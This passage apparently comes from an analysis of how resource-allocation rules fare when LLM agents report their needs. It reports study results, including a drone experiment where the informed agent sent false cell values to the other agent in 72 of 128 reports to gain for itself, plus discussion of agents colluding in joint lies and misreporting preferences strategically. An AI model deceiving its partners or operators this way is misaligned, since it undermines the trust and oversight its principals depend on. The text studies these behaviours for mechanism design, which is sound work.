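Random priority would have worked better here if the operator had offered two blocks of 10 cheap hours instead of a queue. Two of the three agents would have finished, each agent would have had a two-thirds chance of finishing, and there would have been no queue positions to trade. An equal split would have given each agent 6 hours and 40 minutes, only enough for a first stage.

Agents also lied when they had information that others lacked. Huang and colleagues had two drones explore a grid whose cells were worth between −1 and 2 points. Only drone 1 knew the values. In each of four rounds, it told drone 2 what the available cells were worth, drone 2 picked one, and drone 1 picked from the rest. Both had instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own score second. Over eight runs, 72 of drone 1's 128 reports were false, and every run included false reports.

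Drone 1 most often misreported a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2. In the one run that the researchers show in detail, the pair collected the two best cells in every round, so the lies did not lower the team's total and only affected who got the better cell. Drone 1 finished with 8 points and drone 2 with 4. With honest reports, drone 2, which chose first, could have taken the better cell each time. Telling agents to put the team first does not rule out lies like these, and an operator that watches only total output would not notice them.

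Cooperation can also lead agents to bid less. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested agents running on Gemini Pro under the Kelly mechanism, in which each agent pays its bid and receives a proportional share of the resource. Suppose two agents each value the whole resource at 2. If both bid 0.5, each gets half and is left with 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and neither can do better by changing only its own bid. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half and is left with 0.9. But either could make about 1.2 by raising its bid to 0.35 while the other stays at 0.1.

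When instructed to think only of the current round, the agents settled at the selfish outcome. In all three ten-round runs with a different prompt, they moved close to the best joint result. That prompt included the information that everyone would gain if all bids fell together, and advice to signal with low bids and punish opponents that took advantage. Neither prompt included an instruction to be fair, but the agents mentioned fairness in their written reasoning.

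Three runs with a prompt that so favoured cooperation are weak evidence that agents would cooperate without being asked. The agents' restraint was also fragile. In the formula that Yao and colleagues fitted to the agents' behaviour, the weight on other agents' payoffs shrinks as the last round approaches and falls to nearly zero after an opponent deviates. When larger groups could see only the total of all bids, they did not come close to the best joint result.

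Cooperation of this kind might stop agents from telling lies that help one of them at the others' expense, but the same skill would help a pair carry out the joint lies described earlier. Both kinds of cooperation depend on agents seeing what the others did, which is another reason for an operator to keep individual reports private.

### Agents that misjudge their own needs

An agent can honestly report a mistaken ranking. Suppose agent 2 in the running example ranks the machines A, C, B because it believes A suits its job best, but the job actually runs best on C, then A, then B. With the correct ranking, every agent would have a different favourite, and both rules would give each agent the whole of its favourite machine. With the mistaken one, agents 1 and 2 each get only half of A under either rule, and agent 2 also gets half of C. Agent 1 gets a third of C under random priority and a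 quarter under probabilistic serial, and it would rather swap that share for some of agent 2's share of A. Both rules work correctly on the reports they receive, but they have no other information from which to detect the mistake.

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how well models judge what a task needs. Each model faced six problems at once with a single budget, set at 20% or 80% of what it would have used without a limit. The researchers also ran each problem separately at several budget levels to find, in hindsight, the division of the budget that would have solved the most problems. That division beat the model's own in 71 of 72 combinations of model, subject, budget and tool access, and tied in the other.

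The models' failures were usually on problems they could solve when given each one alone. With the tight budget, the most common cause was using too much of it on other problems. With the looser one, they more often stopped after partial progress. The length of the combined prompt does not seem to explain the failures. When two of the models saw all six problems but had to solve only one, they did about 1 percentage point worse on average than when they saw that problem alone. General ability did not predict the failures well either. Models within two points of each other on a composite of more than fifty benchmarks differed by as much as 60.6 percentage points in the fraction of the attainable score they missed.

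The hindsight division is a high standard, since no agent could know in advance which attempts would succeed. *R³-Bench* also measures how models spend a budget, which is a different task from stating a need in advance. Stating a need may well be harder, because a model that misjudges which problem deserves more tokens while working on them will probably not do better before it has started.

Choosing in turn does not solve this problem, because an agent that picks the wrong machine directly is no better off than one that lists it first. For machines, the operator can instead run a short sample of each job on each type of chip and rank the types by speed. This corrects honest mistakes, and it makes deliberate misreporting harder if the agent cannot intentionally slow the sample down.

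### Stronger models and larger systems

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are about a year old, and much stronger models now exist. This is mostly reassuring for random priority, because an agent of any ability can do no better than rank honestly, and stronger models should misunderstand the rule less often. But under probabilistic serial, a model that calculates before it answers would miss fewer chances to gain by misreporting its preferences. Zhou and colleagues' agents with a payoff calculator had a high crossing rate, which fits this, although that experiment did not involve rankings.

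Hoshino and colleagues collected 15,000 reports under random priority, but from only two models and 15 combinations of rankings and cover story. Copies of one model given the same prompt tend to answer alike, so the reports are closer to repeated measurements of two participants than to 15,000 independent observations. For the same reason, a misunderstanding that affects one agent in a single-model fleet is likely to affect many.

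Deployed agents also differ from the ones in these games. No one gives them a true ranking, and their principals may give them instructions that conflict with honest reporting. They compete with the same agents repeatedly, whereas each agent in the ranking experiment reported once. Deployed agents would also seldom see everyone's rankings. The net effect of these differences probably depends on the model and the wording of its instructions. An operator considering probabilistic serial could run the four-case test with its own model and prompts, and repeat it whenever either changes.
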